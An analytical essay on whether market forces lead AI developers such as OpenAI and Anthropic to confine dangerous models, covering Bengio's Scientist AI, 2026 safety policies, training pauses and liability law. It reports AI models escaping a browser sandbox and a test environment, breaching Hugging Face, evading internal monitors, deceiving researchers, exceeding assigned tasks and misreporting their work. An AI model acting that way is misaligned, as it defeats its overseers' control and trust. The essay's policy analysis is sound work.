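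LawZero gives the guardrail a similar role in its newer work. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, LawZero's training method is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. When the wider system has to search or use tools, separate, auditable code does the work, and a guardrail withholds answers that seem too risky. LawZero is in effect planning to supply a safe wrapper along with the oracle. That protects people who use LawZero's version, but someone with the parameters could remove the guardrail and write another wrapper. Bengio's answer to this is the same as it was in the FAQ. He and his colleagues accept that technical solutions can't deal with such risks alone, and also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

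The online essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents. If so, the oracle would be unsafe even without a wrapper.

Commercial demand is also a problem for Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars, and they expect competition to keep favouring more autonomous systems. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that Bengio still rejects the idea that society must accept agents to get the benefits of AI, calling it a false choice. A Scientist AI could propose experiments and predict their results, and leave human researchers to carry them out. He and his co-authors hope that if people could get many of the benefits safely, governments would find it easier to agree on rules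 for the rest.

This works best where customers mainly want knowledge, as in drug research. Someone who wants a flight booked or a program written is paying for the action, and an oracle would leave them to do it themselves. For that part of the market, Bengio proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail on other companies' agents, so that those companies can keep selling them. But he says the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Running a second system like that would add to the cost of every action, and it would sometimes block actions the customer wanted. A developer would gain from the guardrail if it prevented expensive accidents for customers, but if it mostly protected other people, the developer would be in the same position as in the example with two developers.

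LawZero's budget is tiny compared with those of the companies it hopes to influence. Bengio told the Guardian that it aimed to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported that he was much more optimistic about a technical solution, but recognised that most leading labs were still pursuing autonomous agents under pressure for quick returns. Later that year, he told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. He was also urging companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

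## Dangerous models that developers restricted or withheld in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were describing some of their models as dangerous. These models are a better test of Bengio's prediction than ChatGPT and Auto-GPT were in 2023, because caution was more likely to reduce their developers' sales.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August in a post titled *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

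OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped from a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. The skills that make Astra useful to criminals would also help it escape from a box.

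OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first so they could fix their vulnerabilities. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to extend that access to other defenders later. Other customers got a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with monitors that could stop it mid-task.

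The company published a fair amount of evidence for these safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into fulfilling forbidden requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Another test gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

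OpenAI therefore took more precautions with Astra than it had with its 2023 plugins. It defined the dangerous level in advance and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. This is closer to the WebGPT paper's idea that the burden of proof should rise with capability, although OpenAI still decided for itself whether it had met that burden. The precautions also had drawbacks for OpenAI, because the monitors used a lot of computing power and, as it warned customers, would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

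OpenAI did not cut GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed as Critical, off from the world. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added a section to its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, about "dots", a product made up of always-on agents that run on Astra. This fits Bengio's prediction quite well.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the plan over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

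OpenAI's own explanation was milder. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons to hold the model back even if it did not care about outsiders. Its decision may therefore not be a counterexample to Bengio's prediction, even though no law required OpenAI to withhold the model. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. A company that asked it to tidy a customer database would not want it to open other accounts and hide that it had done so.

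The delay was also short, since OpenAI had a replacement for the withheld version on sale within two months. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. ChatGPT's paying subscribers and outside programmers could use the model, and the programmers paid 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*.

### Customers, connections and internal use

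A developer can limit who uses a model, what the model can reach, and whether its own staff use it. Only limits on what the model can reach are boxing in the strict sense. The table compares four measures from 2026. A dash means the measure does not itself impose that kind of limit.

| Measure | Who may use the model | What it can reach | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions | Selected testers first, then other defenders | — | — |
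| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers | — | — |
| OpenAI takes frontier training offline | — | No internet during training | — |
| Anthropic sets a waiting period for new models | — | — | No research on future models for 14 days |

Developers can still use a model they withhold from customers, and AI companies have a strong reason to do so. In a post on how agents were changing its research, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI was withholding Astra from the public that month. The rise coincided with wider use of the programming agent Codex, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown. A model that earns nothing from customers can still have commercial value if it speeds up work on the next one, so companies have a commercial reason to give models autonomy internally as well (premise 2).

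In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic warns that AI systems a developer uses extensively could have the opportunity to manipulate how it trains their successors, and to distort the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports covering any internal model that carries out large-scale research fully autonomously, but this requirement does not oblige it to confine those models.

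OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation for Astra and similar models, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Two weeks is probably enough to catch an obvious problem, but a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass through the waiting period unchanged.

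### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened the commitment by making it depend on competitors.

An appendix sets out two cases in which Anthropic will still delay. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own, in which case Anthropic will delay until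 its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, where Bengio would expect the pressure to be greatest. In the example with two developers, this is the column in which B deploys. Anthropic has promised to confine its model if B confines its own or is far behind, but not to delay if B is close and deploys. The competitor appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

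Anthropic explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

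This is strong evidence that competition weakens restraint, because it comes from the company that had made the promise. It is weaker evidence that the profit motive does, because a charity that believed its presence made the race safer could reason the same way. But the reasoning also suited the financial interests of a company valued at $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November.

Feasibility also explained some of the change. In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might be impossible to reach without collective action. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A developer that had promised to pause until it reached that standard might have had to stop indefinitely,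 even if it had no rivals.

### The pauses and what they cost

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

In September, another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI now considered it responsible to train frontier models "with no internet access", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It had previously kept a few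 connections open to services such as logging and authentication. When it set AI agents to look for ways out, they found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services.

These failures support the technical claim that boxes can fail, though in a way that Bengio's answer on air gaps does not mention. OpenAI's agents could exploit flaws in the software meant to contain them, so they didn't need to persuade an operator or wait for a leak.

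Taking training offline is probably the clearest case in 2026 of a developer boxing a dangerous system without a legal duty to do so. Boxing costs a developer the least during training, because customers pay a good deal for a finished model that can browse the web and nothing for a half-trained one. Bengio's prediction is about deployment, and OpenAI kept selling connected agents.

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain away. The company moved pre-training (the first main stage of training) of its next model from November to January, and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no security incident had prompted the decision. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. On those figures,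 Anthropic's own policy probably did not require it to wait, because its lead, if it had one, was small.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that holding models back had led to "costly delays". He also claimed that the company had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz only partly agreed, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

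### When the market rewards caution

The market's reaction to the delay complicates Bengio's argument. Anthropic's shares rose by 8% on the news, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cited the Financial Times. That is a gain of roughly $100 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. If investors reward caution, companies may confine dangerous models without a law requiring it.

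Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader version of this objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt that competition has to produce a race to the bottom, and their examples include self-driving cars. Safety and commercial success have gone together in that industry. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise lost its permits in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

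Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described how competition between companies affects AI safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that customers, courts and regulators can all give a company reasons to develop AI responsibly. When they do, competition doesn't harm safety, and may improve it, as long as customers can recognise a safe product and want one. Competition reduces safety when those pressures are weak and being first is worth a lot. They also argue that companies cooperate more easily when they trust one another and have little to gain by breaking an agreement.

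The rise in Anthropic's shares only weakly supports the objection. The price had already fallen by about a third since the first day of trading, and a one-day rise can have many causes. Investors may have liked the delay because Anthropic still had plenty to sell, or because they expected rivals to slow down too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, so the announcement may also have helped its reputation.

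A deeper problem with the comparison to cars is that car accidents are frequent enough to count, while AI catastrophes may not be. Suppose one AI developer runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and another runs a 0.1% risk. After ten years, the first has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the second about a 99% chance. Although the second developer is ten times safer, customers would most likely see no catastrophe from either.

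Liability also stops working properly when the harm exceeds the company's value. If a developer worth $1.3 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. Its owners can lose no more than the company, so their expected loss is at most $13 billion. Even with perfect courts, they would leave 87% of the expected harm out of their calculation. In the example with two developers, this amounts to capping the penalty at the amount that would bankrupt a developer.

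The people at risk also don't have to be customers. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. An organisation that never bought anything from OpenAI can't punish it by buying less, though it can sue or complain in public.

The market can act too late even in aviation, where crashes are highly visible. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing hid the plane's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and it paid heavily only after people had died.

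The objection still holds for smaller accidents. Embarrassing breaches led OpenAI to pause, patch its systems and take training offline, and some of those measures should also make a catastrophe less likely. Market pressure seems quite effective at getting developers to prevent the kind of accident they have already had, but Bengio is mainly concerned about a kind that may happen only once.

### Bengio's position and the law

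In a CBS News interview in autumn 2026, Bengio talked far more about speed than about profit. The Hugging Face incident and the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had made him expect serious trouble sooner than he had before. He saw the computing power used to train the next generation of models as the most urgent place to act. He repeated his earlier warning that models can leak, and added that others can copy the methods behind them.

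A limit on training goes further than boxing because it would keep some systems from existing, rather than limit what a finished system can do, as an air gap does. Bengio left open how a slowdown in training should work, and thought that no serious discussion would begin until people understood the danger. He was hopeful that governments could act quickly, as they had in the pandemic, without waiting a decade for an international agreement.

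In 2023 Bengio asked for laws that would make developers demonstrate safety before deployment and limit how far powerful systems could act in the world. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act does not require developers to keep a model confined until the Commission is satisfied.

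American law requires less. Anthropic lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that make developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A penalty that small puts a company worth more than $1 trillion in the same position as the polluting firm in Bengio's argument.

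In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an even weaker White House accord with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Scripps News described it as a commitment to self-police.

The proposal closest to Bengio's now comes from a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes'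 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The strictest boxes remain voluntary until a legislature passes a law like this. OpenAI intends to keep its frontier training offline until it judges for itself that its safeguards are adequate.
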